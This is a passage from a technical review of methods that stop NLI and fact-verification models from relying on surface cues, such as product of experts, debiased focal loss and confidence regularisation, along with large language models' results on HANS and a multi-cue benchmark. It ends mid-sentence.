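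Suppose a phrase occurs in 80 refuted claims, 10 supported claims and 10 claims without enough information. If each refuted claim has a weight of 1 and each of the other 20 claims has a weight of 8, each label has a total weight of 80, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Real claims contain several phrases, and a weight that balances one may unbalance another, so the search has to balance all the phrases together. Reweighting cannot help with a phrase that occurs under only one label, because that label's share stays at 100%.

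The method weakened the label cues in the training data, as intended. The refuted share for "did not" fell from 83% to 35%, and the shares for the other nine phrases that had ranked highest by LMI ended up between 30% and 35%. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on Symmetric FEVER but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER. ESIM gained 3.4 points on Symmetric FEVER and lost 4.8 on FEVER.

BERT's generalisation gap shrank only from 27.9 to 23.0 points, and a third of that reduction came from the lower FEVER score. This is probably because the weights balance each phrase separately, while BERT can combine several words that are uninformative on their own.

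### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

A bias model can pick up such combinations. For FEVER, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the claims alone, together with a BERT model that received both texts. If the bias model gives label k the probability bₖ and the main model gives it mₖ, the combined probability is

pₖ = bₖmₖ / Σⱼ bⱼmⱼ.

Product of experts adds the log-probabilities of the main model and a bias model, then normalises the result. Training minimises −log p for the correct label, where p is the combined probability. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

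If the bias model gives a pair's three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the untrained main model gives each label one third, the combined probabilities are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is then −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 if the cue is right and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 if it is wrong. In ordinary training, the loss would be ln 3 ≈ 1.099 in both cases.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed debiased focal loss, which uses the bias model only to weight each example. Its loss for an example with correct label y is

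−(1 − b_y)^γ · log m_y,

where γ sets how strongly the loss discounts examples that the bias model gets right. They used γ = 2. This table compares the losses for the same pair. The gradient columns give the size of the push on the main model's score for the correct label.

| Training loss | Loss, cue right | Loss, cue wrong | Gradient, cue right | Gradient, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
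| Product of experts | 0.223 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Debiased focal loss | 0.044 | 0.890 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

A pair that contradicts the cue has 4.5 times as much influence as a pair that fits it under product of experts, and about 20 times as much under debiased focal loss.

Product of experts discourages the main model from learning the cue. Suppose the cue is right in 80 of 100 such pairs, each of the other two labels is correct in 10, and the bias model outputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 accordingly. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 2.303 ≈ 0.64. If it also learns the cue and outputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the product becomes an overconfident 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, and the average loss rises to about 0.86. The main model can lower the loss only by using information that the bias model lacks, such as the evidence.

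Debiased focal loss lacks this balance. In the same 100 pairs, the 80 that fit the cue have a total weight of 80 × 0.04 = 3.2, and the other 20 have 20 × 0.81 = 16.2. A main model whose only input is the cue would then learn to give the cue's label a probability of only 16%, so it would still use the cue, but in reverse. With γ = 1 the probability is 47%, so γ and the cue's reliability determine whether the method corrects too little or too much.

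Training with debiased focal loss can greatly reduce a model's overall accuracy. InferSent, a weaker model than BERT, fell from 84.2% to 73.5% on SNLI, but rose from 68.9% to 73.1% on the hard part of the test, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. BERT lost one point overall and gained 2.5 points on the hard part.

For HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues needed a different bias model, because a hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. The new model's inputs were a yes-or-no feature for each of the three heuristics and features that measured how similar the two texts are.

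### Lowering confidence

Product of experts reduces what a model learns from examples that fit the cue, although most of those examples have nothing wrong with them. Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation to keep these examples in use. They first train an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, and record its probabilities t for each training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to β, the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label:

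sₖ = tₖ^(1−β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1−β).

A new BERT model learns to match the flattened probabilities s instead of the original labels. Its loss for an example is −Σₖ sₖ · log mₖ.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. If the cue is right, with β = 0.8, the exponent is 0.2 and the targets become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If the cue is wrong, with β = 0.1, they become about 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06. In both cases the model is trained to give the correct label the highest probability, but that probability is much lower when the cue alone would have been enough.

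On HANS, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% without lowering its accuracy on MNLI. Training the second model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without a bias model, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so part of the gain did not come from targeting the cue.

### Cues that nobody has named

These methods require someone to suspect a particular cue and build a bias model for it. *Learning from others' mistakes* removes the need to identify the cue by assuming that a small model trained on the full task will mostly pick up cues. Its bias model, which the paper calls a weak learner, is TinyBERT. It has about 4 million parameters and receives both texts.

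On MNLI, TinyBERT did learn the familiar cues. It scored 99.8% on the entailed pairs in HANS and 0.4% on the non-entailed pairs. The paper also examined 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

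The method trains TinyBERT first, then freezes it and trains the main model by product of experts. A case with two labels shows how TinyBERT's errors affect the main model's training. Let w and m be TinyBERT's and the main model's scores for the correct label. The gradient on m has size 1 − σ(w + m), where σ turns a score into a probability. If the main model is undecided (m = 0), the gradient is 0.007 when TinyBERT is confidently right (w = 5), 0.5 when it is undecided (w = 0) and 0.993 when it is confidently wrong (w = −5). When TinyBERT is confidently wrong, the gradient is 0.5 even if the main model is confidently right (m = 5).

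The method depends on how weak the weak learner is. When the weak learner was a BERT model with 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but only 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger weak learner had solved most of the task, and most of the remaining gradient came from its errors, so the main model learned to contradict it. The method has no rule for how strong the weak learner should be, and without a test such as HANS, a developer can only watch for a falling score on ordinary data.

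Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, look for cues in the behaviour of a trained model. They use its gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the correct label, and treat the highest-scoring words as possible cues. A bias model that sees only those words then estimates how biased the example is. The more uneven its predictions, the more likely the method is to hide the words during training. The loss is

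L = −log p(correct label) + λ · JSD(p_original, p_masked),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the model outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the original text and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the masked one, the divergence is about 0.15. If it gives the same probabilities to both, the divergence is zero.

The weakness of this approach is that a word may contribute a great deal because it matters. In "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", hiding "not" ought to change the answer, but the second term penalises a model whose answer changes. Li and colleagues recognise this, so they hide words only some of the time. This gave 59.2% on version 1 of Symmetric FEVER, compared with 55.1% when they hid words every time.

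In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for named cues. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the label, and a second language model checks the edits. If removing the pattern clearly lowers a classifier's probability for the associated label, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on it.

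The search found ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model detectably relied on the pattern of a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", although it makes the odds of contradiction about ten times higher. That test used only 27 edited examples, so it could have missed a small effect. A strong correlation in the data is so a poor guide to which cues a model has learned. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns as features for a bias model in product of experts. The version that did best on HANS also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

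### Scores on the two tests

The table lists BERT's accuracy before and after debiasing. Margins are standard deviations over repeated runs, and a blank cell means there is no figure. Learned-mixin is a variant of product of experts in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example.

| Source and method | Runs | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 | MNLI | HANS, overall |
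|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues: BERT | | 86.2% | 58.3% | | | |
| – re-weighting | | 84.6% | 61.6% | | | |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: BERT | 4 (HANS) | 86.0% | 56.5% | | 84.5% | 61.9% ± 1.9 |
| – product of experts | 4 (HANS) | 86.5% | 66.3% | | 84.2% | 66.3% ± 0.6 |
| – debiased focal loss | 4 (HANS) | 83.1% | 64.0% | | 84.0% | 69.3% ± 0.2 |
| Utama and colleagues: BERT | 5 | 85.8% | 57.9% ± 1.1 | 64.4% ± 0.6 | 84.3% | 61.1% ± 1.1 |
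| – re-weighting | 5 | 85.5% | 61.7% ± 1.1 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | | |
| – product of experts | 5 | 83.3% | 61.7% ± 1.5 | 65.5% ± 0.7 | | 69.2% ± 2.6 |
| – learned-mixin | 5 | 83.1% | 60.4% ± 2.4 | 64.9% ± 1.6 | | 64.9% ± 2.4 |
| – confidence regularisation | 5 | 86.4% | 60.5% ± 0.4 | 66.2% ± 0.6 | 84.3% | 69.1% ± 1.2 |
| *Learning from others' mistakes*: BERT | 6 | 85.6% | 55.1% ± 1.5 | | 84.5% | 62.4% |
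| – weak learner | 6 | 82.0% | 60.0% ± 3.3 | | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| – weak learner plus ordinary loss | 6 | 85.3% | 57.9% ± 1.4 | | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Li and colleagues: BERT | | 85.6% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| – divergence-based regularisation | | 86.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% | 84.5% | 68.6% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava: BERT | 3 | | | | 84.6% | 52.4% ± 1.7 |
| – product of experts | 3 | | | | 83.7% | 63.8% ± 4.1 |
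| – with extra weighting | 3 | | | | | 65.0% ± 4.4 |

Li and colleagues list the same BERT scores as *Learning from others' mistakes* on FEVER, Symmetric FEVER version 1, MNLI and HANS. They may have copied these scores from that paper. If so, the gains they report combine the effect of their method with differences in training code.

With product of experts, Symmetric FEVER scores range from 60.0% when the bias model is a weak learner (TinyBERT) to 66.3% when it sees only the claim. One reason is that the claim-only model can rely only on claim cues, which Symmetric FEVER balances, while TinyBERT also reads the evidence. When TinyBERT gets a pair right by comparing the claim with the evidence, the main model gets little training signal for making the same comparison, so the method discards some useful training along with the cues. The FEVER scores support this explanation, since BERT's accuracy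 rose by half a point with the claim-only model and fell by 3.6 points with TinyBERT.

The bias model's input cannot be the whole explanation, because Utama and colleagues also used a claim-only bias model and reached only 61.7% on the same version. Of the 6.3 points between the highest and lowest scores, 4.6 separate two claim-only models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together, whereas Utama and colleagues trained the bias model first, and their bias models had different designs. The 66.3% also comes without a margin, and the six runs with a weak learner had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. (*Learning from others' mistakes* reprints the FEVER score that goes with the 66.3% as 84.5% instead of 86.5%, which makes the claim-only model look more costly than it was.)

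All four methods scored between 60.4% and 61.7% on version 1 in the experiments of Utama and colleagues, where training conditions were most similar. Balancing phrase counts worked as well there as the methods that need a bias model.

### Less reliance on claims, or more use of evidence

Debiasing can raise a model's score on version 1 of Symmetric FEVER just by making its guesses more random, even if the model uses the evidence no more than before. This is because a claim-only rule can score as little as 33.3% on the generated pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

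The rough calculation given earlier, in which BERT compares claim and evidence in 37% of the sets and otherwise follows the claim, shows how large this effect could be. If debiasing replaced the claim-only rule with a coin toss and changed nothing else, the score would rise from 58.3% to about 69%, higher than any method in the table. Over complete sets of four, the score would be about 69% both before and after debiasing, because both rules get 50%.

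Version 2, which appears to consist of complete sets, is thus the better test of whether a model has learned to use the evidence. The gains that Utama and colleagues measured on it are smaller:

| Method | Change on version 1 | Change on version 2 | Implied change on original pairs | Change on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | +3.8 | +2.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Product of experts | +3.8 | +1.1 | −7.0 | −2.5 |
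| Learned-mixin | +2.5 | +0.5 | −5.5 | −2.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | +2.6 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The third column of figures assumes that a quarter of version 2 is original FEVER pairs and that the rest behaves like version 1. The implied change on the original pairs is then four times the change on version 2 minus three times the change on version 1. This calculation magnifies small errors in the scores, but the pattern is plausible. The two methods that lost most on FEVER also seem to have lost most on the original pairs, and much of their gain on version 1 disappears when those pairs are included.

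### What the HANS gains consist of

On HANS, debiased models still fail on most non-entailed subsequence pairs, such as "The banker behind the authors ran" with "The authors ran".

| Method | Entailed, all groups | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: BERT | 98% | 49% | 7% | 20% |
| – product of experts | 96% | 59% | 15% | 36% |
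| – debiased focal loss | 90% | 71% | 24% | 50% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava: BERT | 99% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| – product of experts with extra weighting | 93% | 55% | 19% | 35% |

The bias model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had a feature for this heuristic, but a model trained with debiased focal loss still misclassified three quarters of these pairs. This would be expected if the training data limits performance. Changing the loss can give more weight to the 14 non-entailed pairs of this kind in MNLI, but it cannot add new ones.

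(The entailed scores in the last two rows follow from the overall and non-entailed scores. Ravuru and Srivastava say that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97% for all methods except one, which does not fit their other figures.)

Debiased focal loss also lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by eight points, as expected from its tendency to use the cue in reverse. But the model also became better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, so the shift towards "non-entailment" does not explain the whole gain. BERT with ordinary training output "entailment" 24 percentage points more often for entailed pairs than for non-entailed pairs, and debiased focal loss increased this difference to 39 points.

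How impressive a gain looks depends on the starting point. Ravuru and Srivastava report a 12.6-point improvement for BERT, but from a baseline of 52.4%, about ten points below ordinary BERT in most of the other papers. In the same experiments, RoBERTa started from 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points. Its accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 30% to 40%. Bhargava and colleagues reached 69.0% with an ordinary loss and their own training code, four points above Ravuru and Srivastava's debiased BERT and about level with the best untuned methods in the table.

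Results also vary widely between runs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's three runs without the extra weighting, the debiased BERT scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

Some of the improvement may not come from removing the overlap cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also gave the bias model ten single words that predict labels in MNLI. Single words cannot express overlap between two texts, yet these alone raised overall HANS accuracy by about eight points, to 60.5%, compared with 11 points for their patterns under the same method. The comparison is weak because it sets a single run against averages of three, but it agrees with Utama and colleagues' finding that training on a teacher's probabilities helps without any bias model. Changes to the loss may simply shift training towards hard examples.

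### Tuning on the test

Neither HANS nor version 1 of Symmetric FEVER has a development set. Developers therefore have to keep the default value of γ or the penalty weight, choose one using ordinary data, which gives little guidance, or choose one using the test results. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that Clark and colleagues, who introduced learned-mixin in 2019, selected their model on the test set.

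For a fair comparison, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tuned debiased focal loss on HANS, trying five values of γ and keeping the best, γ = 3. This raised HANS accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%. Choosing γ on the test set therefore added 2.7 points, compared with 7.4 from the method itself. A reader comparing an untuned learned-mixin with a tuned focal loss could easily mistake the effect of tuning for a difference between methods. Utama and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping learned-mixin's default setting, and their own method has no such setting to choose.

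A bias model can also be built using knowledge of the test. The yes-or-no features that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used for HANS encode the three heuristics that McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test. This is a legitimate way to check whether a loss can suppress a known cue, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones. Teney, Kafle and colleagues criticised both habits in research on answering questions about images, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020).

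Gains are smaller on tests not built around the targeted cue. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model and tested it on other datasets. On the ten datasets whose cues are less like SNLI's, debiased focal loss gained 0.7 to 1.7 points and product of experts gained 0.2 to 3.8. They tuned the strength of debiasing on a development set for each dataset, so these figures somewhat favour the methods. On MNLI, whose hypotheses have much the same cues as SNLI's, both methods produced either no gain or a small loss.

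### Side effects

Debiasing can make a model worse at examples it would otherwise have got right. Utama and colleagues found that using product of experts against the overlap cue lowered MNLI test accuracy by 1.6 points, and that most of the loss came from examples the bias model could solve. When they put the bias model back after training, MNLI accuracy recovered and HANS accuracy fell to its old level. During training, the main model had relied on the bias model for those examples instead of learning a better rule, so it lost accuracy on them once the bias model was removed.

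The cost is higher where the cue is more common. In QQP, the dataset of duplicate questions, a bias model with only word-overlap features gets almost 80% of the training examples right. On PAWS, the matching high-overlap test, the methods mostly traded one kind of error for another:

| BERT trained on QQP | PAWS: duplicates | PAWS: non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 97% | 10% |
| Product of experts | 71% | 50% |
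| Confidence regularisation | 91% | 20% |

Product of experts separates the two kinds of pair better than confidence regularisation, but it also misses 29% of the duplicates, compared with 3% for confidence regularisation. The last column alone therefore makes its advantage look larger than it is.

Confidence regularisation improved BERT's calibration, a side effect that may be welcome. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a label 80% probability. On MNLI, the average difference between BERT's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.0 points to 5.4, compared with 7.7 for product of experts and 9.9 for learned-mixin.

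A debiased model may also still rely on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much editing out a pattern lowered a model's probability for the associated label. After product of experts, this effect was 52% smaller on average than in ordinary BERT, with a standard deviation of 23 points over three runs. Fine-tuning BERT on groups balanced by pattern and label reduced the effect more, by 62%, but scored lower on HANS, the test meant to reveal such reliance (56.8%, compared with 63.8% for product of experts).

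*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that classifiers trained to recover the cue from a model's internal vectors do so more easily after debiasing. A model that has learned to use a cue in reverse, as debiased focal loss can encourage, still has to detect it. Even a model that makes proper exceptions to the overlap heuristic may need to detect overlap to determine which examples require closer analysis. The finding shows that changing how a model uses a cue is different from removing it, not that debiasing failed. Later fine-tuning on similar data could therefore probably bring the heuristic back.

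Training a model to ignore one cue may also make it rely more on others. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) reported this effect in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, using tests designed to reveal cues that the debiasing method had not targeted. The experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show at least that debiasing against one cue does not protect a model against another. Debiasing BERT against hypothesis cues raised its accuracy on hard MNLI pairs by up to 1.7 points but left HANS accuracy at 60.4% or 60.6%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary BERT, a difference within the variation between runs. Debiasing against word overlap raised HANS accuracy by up to 7.4 points and accuracy on the hard pairs by no more than 0.4. Using both bias models together recovered most of both gains. With debiased focal loss, the combination reached 69.1% on HANS and 78.4% on the hard pairs, where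 ordinary BERT scored 77.6%.

A developer can combine bias models this way only for cues that someone has identified. The people who wrote ANLI's examples could use any trick that fooled a model, so they were not limited to those cues. When BERT was trained using product of experts with the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava had found, it scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on ANLI's three rounds, still below the 33% expected from guessing.

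## Large language models on the same tests

Nearly all the scores so far come from encoders fine-tuned on MNLI or FEVER. A language model that is only prompted may not have been fine-tuned on either, so the shortage of exceptions in MNLI does not directly explain its errors. Prompted models have done far better on HANS than BERT did in 2019, but most of those whose scores are reported by label still output "entailment" too often, and they fail on different sentences.

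### Eight examples and a yes-or-no question

In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested ten language models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. Each prompt contained eight solved MNLI pairs followed by one HANS pair. The model had to answer yes or no to a question of the form "Is it definitely true that the lawyer advised the actor?" In a second version, the solved examples also described the grammar of the two sentences, and the model wrote a similar description before its answer. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

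The overall scores in this table are averages of the two labels.

| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Overall | Entailed, with description | Not entailed, with description | Overall, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 69% | 99% | 2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 86.5% | 97% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 91% | 81.5% | 97% | 57% | 77% |
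| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97% | 70% | 83.5% | 100% | 48% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 39% | 60.5% | 8% | 9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97% | 64% | 80.5% | 97% | 58% | 77.5% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 79% | 99% | 55% | 77% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 69.5% | 100% | 46% | 73% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 94% | 68% | 81% | 98% | 51% | 74.5% |
| CodeLlama, 34B | 89% | 69% | 79% | 68% | 79% | 73.5% |

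GPT-4 scored higher overall than the crowd workers tested by McCoy and colleagues, who got 76% right. The workers did about equally well on both labels, but GPT-4 was right on 97% of the entailed pairs and 64% of the non-entailed pairs. With 300 pairs per label, the standard error of each GPT-4 score is below three points, so chance cannot explain the 33-point gap.

Model size explains little of the variation in scores. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and PaLM has 540 billion, yet their overall scores are two points apart. Mueller and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which GPT-3 and the far smaller RoBERTa scored about the same on HANS after training on MNLI.

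Further training after pretraining seems to matter more. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, scored 21 points lower than PaLM on the non-entailed pairs. This may be because instruction data can include NLI pairs written by crowd workers, in which word overlap predicts entailment, but the experiment did not test this.

A comparison of two GPT-3.5 models shows why results on both labels are needed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it generalised less well than text-davinci-002 on separate sentence-rewriting tasks. On HANS, the main difference is that text-davinci-003 answers "yes" more often. It scored lower on the non-entailed pairs (70% against 91%) but 25 points higher on the entailed pairs, so its overall score is two points higher.

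### Which heuristic is left

The large models mostly get the lexical overlap group right. This table shows their accuracy on non-entailed pairs without the grammatical descriptions, next to BERT's 2019 results.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 94% | 48% | 49% |
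| PaLM | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 99% | 78% | 27% |

Every large model here except Flan-PaLM scored 94% to 99% in the first group, which rules out the lexical overlap heuristic for those models. Flan-PaLM scored 78%, which is also far too high for a model that strictly followed the heuristic. It scored 3% in the last group, as the constituent heuristic predicts, because it answered "yes" to almost any complete clause in the premise, whether the clause followed "if", "or" or "supposedly". The narrower heuristics therefore persisted more than the broad one, at least in these models. Each score is based on only 100 pairs and has a standard error of up to five points.

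The same division helps explain why the written descriptions lowered accuracy. Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can make models rely more on syntactic heuristics. With descriptions, text-davinci-002 fell from 88% to 38% on the non-entailed constituent pairs and code-davinci-002 from 74% to 35%. In the overlap group they fell by only 14 and 5 points. The descriptions list subjects, verbs and objects, so they can show that two nouns have changed places. But in "If the students danced, the manager resigned" and "The students danced", the students are the subject of the same verb, and a list of roles leaves out "if", the word that prevents the entailment.

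The result is therefore much stronger evidence against this kind of description than against reasoning in general. The descriptions were also unreliable: in a sample output for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The lawyer advised the actor", the model wrongly labels the actor as the subject of the second sentence and outputs "yes".

In the first table, Flan-PaLM is the only model whose overall score improved with descriptions. CodeLlama's accuracy rose by ten points on non-entailed pairs but fell by 21 points on entailed pairs, so it had only become more likely to answer "no". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9% with descriptions. To score that low on a yes-or-no test, it would have to give the opposite of the correct answer nearly every time, so it more likely failed to give a usable answer to most questions.

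### Newer models, without a breakdown by label

Later papers report only overall HANS accuracy. Madaan and colleagues ran six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on all 30,000 pairs and found that the larger models in each family scored higher. They also pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens (word pieces) and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, never rose above chance on HANS, but it also did no better than chance on MNLI or SNLI. It generally could not do the task in this format, so its HANS score can't be used to tell whether it relied on overlap.

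In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open models. The models were prompted to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The prompt included no examples in the zero-shot setting and three MNLI examples, one per label, in the few-shot setting. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, and the scores are averages of three runs.

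| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | HANS, zero-shot | MNLI, few-shot | HANS, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 69.9% |

Although there are no scores by label, the overall score sets a limit on how one-sided a model can be. HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, so if E and N are the accuracies on the two,

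(E + N)/2 = 76.2%, and so E + N = 152.4%.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100% on either the entailed or the non-entailed pairs, so Qwen3-235B was right on at least 52.4% of each. The same calculation gives minimums of 47.4% for Gemma3-27B and 31.0% for Llama3.1-8B. All three are well above BERT's 12% on non-entailed pairs.

These are minimum values, and the true scores could be well above them. Qwen3-235B could have got every entailed pair right and barely half of the others, which would mean that it still leans strongly towards entailment. It could also have got about 76% of each right, as the crowd workers did, which would mean that it has no such lean.

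The scores are modest compared with those of fine-tuned encoders. The larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, reached 77% to 82% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. Qwen3-235B has more than 600 times as many parameters and scored about the same. The comparison is uneven because RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, including the few hundred exceptions to the heuristic. Still, it shows that a pretrained model's size does not alone determine its score. Even GPT-4o reached only 82% with the plain prompt that Min and colleagues used.

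### Several cues pointing the same way

Sun and colleagues argue that recent models can resist one cue but not several at once. They first looked for cues that still affect GPT-5.1. For each candidate cue, they took 3,000 MNLI pairs with the cue, split equally among the three labels, and counted how often the model gave each label. An unaffected model should give each one about a third of the time.

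| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of words overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Less than 20% of words overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| High similarity in meaning | 40.7% | 24.0% | 35.2% |
| Low similarity in meaning | 24.7% | 44.0% | 31.3% |
| Hypothesis shorter by more than five words | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| A speculative word such as "might" | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |

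(An automatic score, BERTScore, measured the similarity in meaning.)

The difference between high overlap (43.1%) and low overlap (31.6%) suggests that overlap still affects GPT-5.1. The last two cues have no matching set without the cue. If GPT-5.1 outputs "neutral" too rarely on MNLI in general, those two rows would look much the same even if the cues had no effect.

The benchmark, MB-Ben, uses four of these cues (high overlap, high similarity, a short hypothesis and a speculative word) and adds a fifth, the pronoun "he" for someone in a job that mostly men do. All five favour entailment. Sun and colleagues generated 6,000 pairs with all five cues, again with equal numbers of each label, and another 6,000 with three of the five cues in each pair.

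They report that accuracy falls rapidly as the number of cues rises from one (their count for HANS) to three and then five. But guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS and 33.3% on MB-Ben, so the next table also shows, in brackets, each zero-shot score rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | HANS | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2% (52) | 68.6% (53) | 53.2% (30) |
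| Gemma3-27B | 73.7% (47) | 71.8% (58) | 46.7% (20) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.5% (31) | 49.6% (24) | 34.2% (1) |

After this correction, the two larger models no longer score lower with three cues than on HANS. All three models still score lower with five cues than with three, and Llama3.1-8B does no better than guessing with five.

Sun and colleagues also tested four newer models or settings with "thinking", in which the model writes out free-form reasoning before it answers.

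| Model | Three cues | Three cues, thinking | Five cues | Five cues, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Thinking raised every score, unlike the grammatical descriptions of 2023. It removed more than half of GPT-5.1's errors with three cues, but no model gained more than 2.3 points with five cues. (The first score for Qwen3-235B is uncertain, since the paper gives 68.6% elsewhere for what seems to be the same test.) The paper concludes that thinking is not worth its cost here, which fits the five-cue results but not GPT-5.1's result with three cues. Thinking was limited to 8,192 tokens, and any reasoning that ran longer would have ended without an answer.

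### Whether "he" is a claim

Something other than the number of cues may explain why thinking helps so little with all five. These invented pairs follow the MB-Ben templates:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label in MB-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Robin is a welder by trade. He repairs old bicycles and scooters for the local school every weekend in spring. | He probably repairs old bicycles and scooters for the local school. | entailment |
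| Robin, a welder by trade, repairs old bicycles and scooters for the local school every weekend in spring. | He probably repairs old bicycles and scooters for the local school. | neutral |

The second premise does not state Robin's gender. Robin may be a woman, so Sun and colleagues treat "he" as an unsupported claim and label the pair neutral. The neutral pairs use the same actions as the entailed ones, so only the pronoun separates the two labels.

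The label is defensible under a strict definition, since a premise about a female welder would not make a sentence about "him" true. It also catches the mistake of inferring someone's gender from their job. But NLI annotators usually assume that both sentences describe the same situation. Under that assumption, "he" means Robin, the only person mentioned, and the question is whether Robin repairs bicycles. The answer is then entailment, and Robin's gender is background rather than part of what the sentence asserts.

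A model that read every neutral pair this way and made no other mistakes would score 66.7% on MB-Ben. All the five-cue scores are below that figure, so disagreement about "he" could account for most of the best models' errors. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 would get its score of 63.4% with thinking if it got every entailed pair, 90% of the contradictions and no neutral pairs right. But Sun and colleagues also report high error rates on contradictions, so the pronoun doesn't explain all the errors.

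Some of the other labels are also disputable, because the speculative words include "must" and "may", which can also express obligation and permission. For example, "He repairs bicycles" does not entail "He must repair bicycles" if "must" means that he has to.

A human baseline would help here, but the paper has none. Three of its authors checked that the pairs of actions entail or contradict each other, but the neutral label came only from the template. If ordinary readers also chose entailment for most neutral pairs, a score near 60% would be unremarkable.

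The pronoun cue had a strong effect even alone. GPT-5.1 gave these answers on sets with equal numbers of each label:

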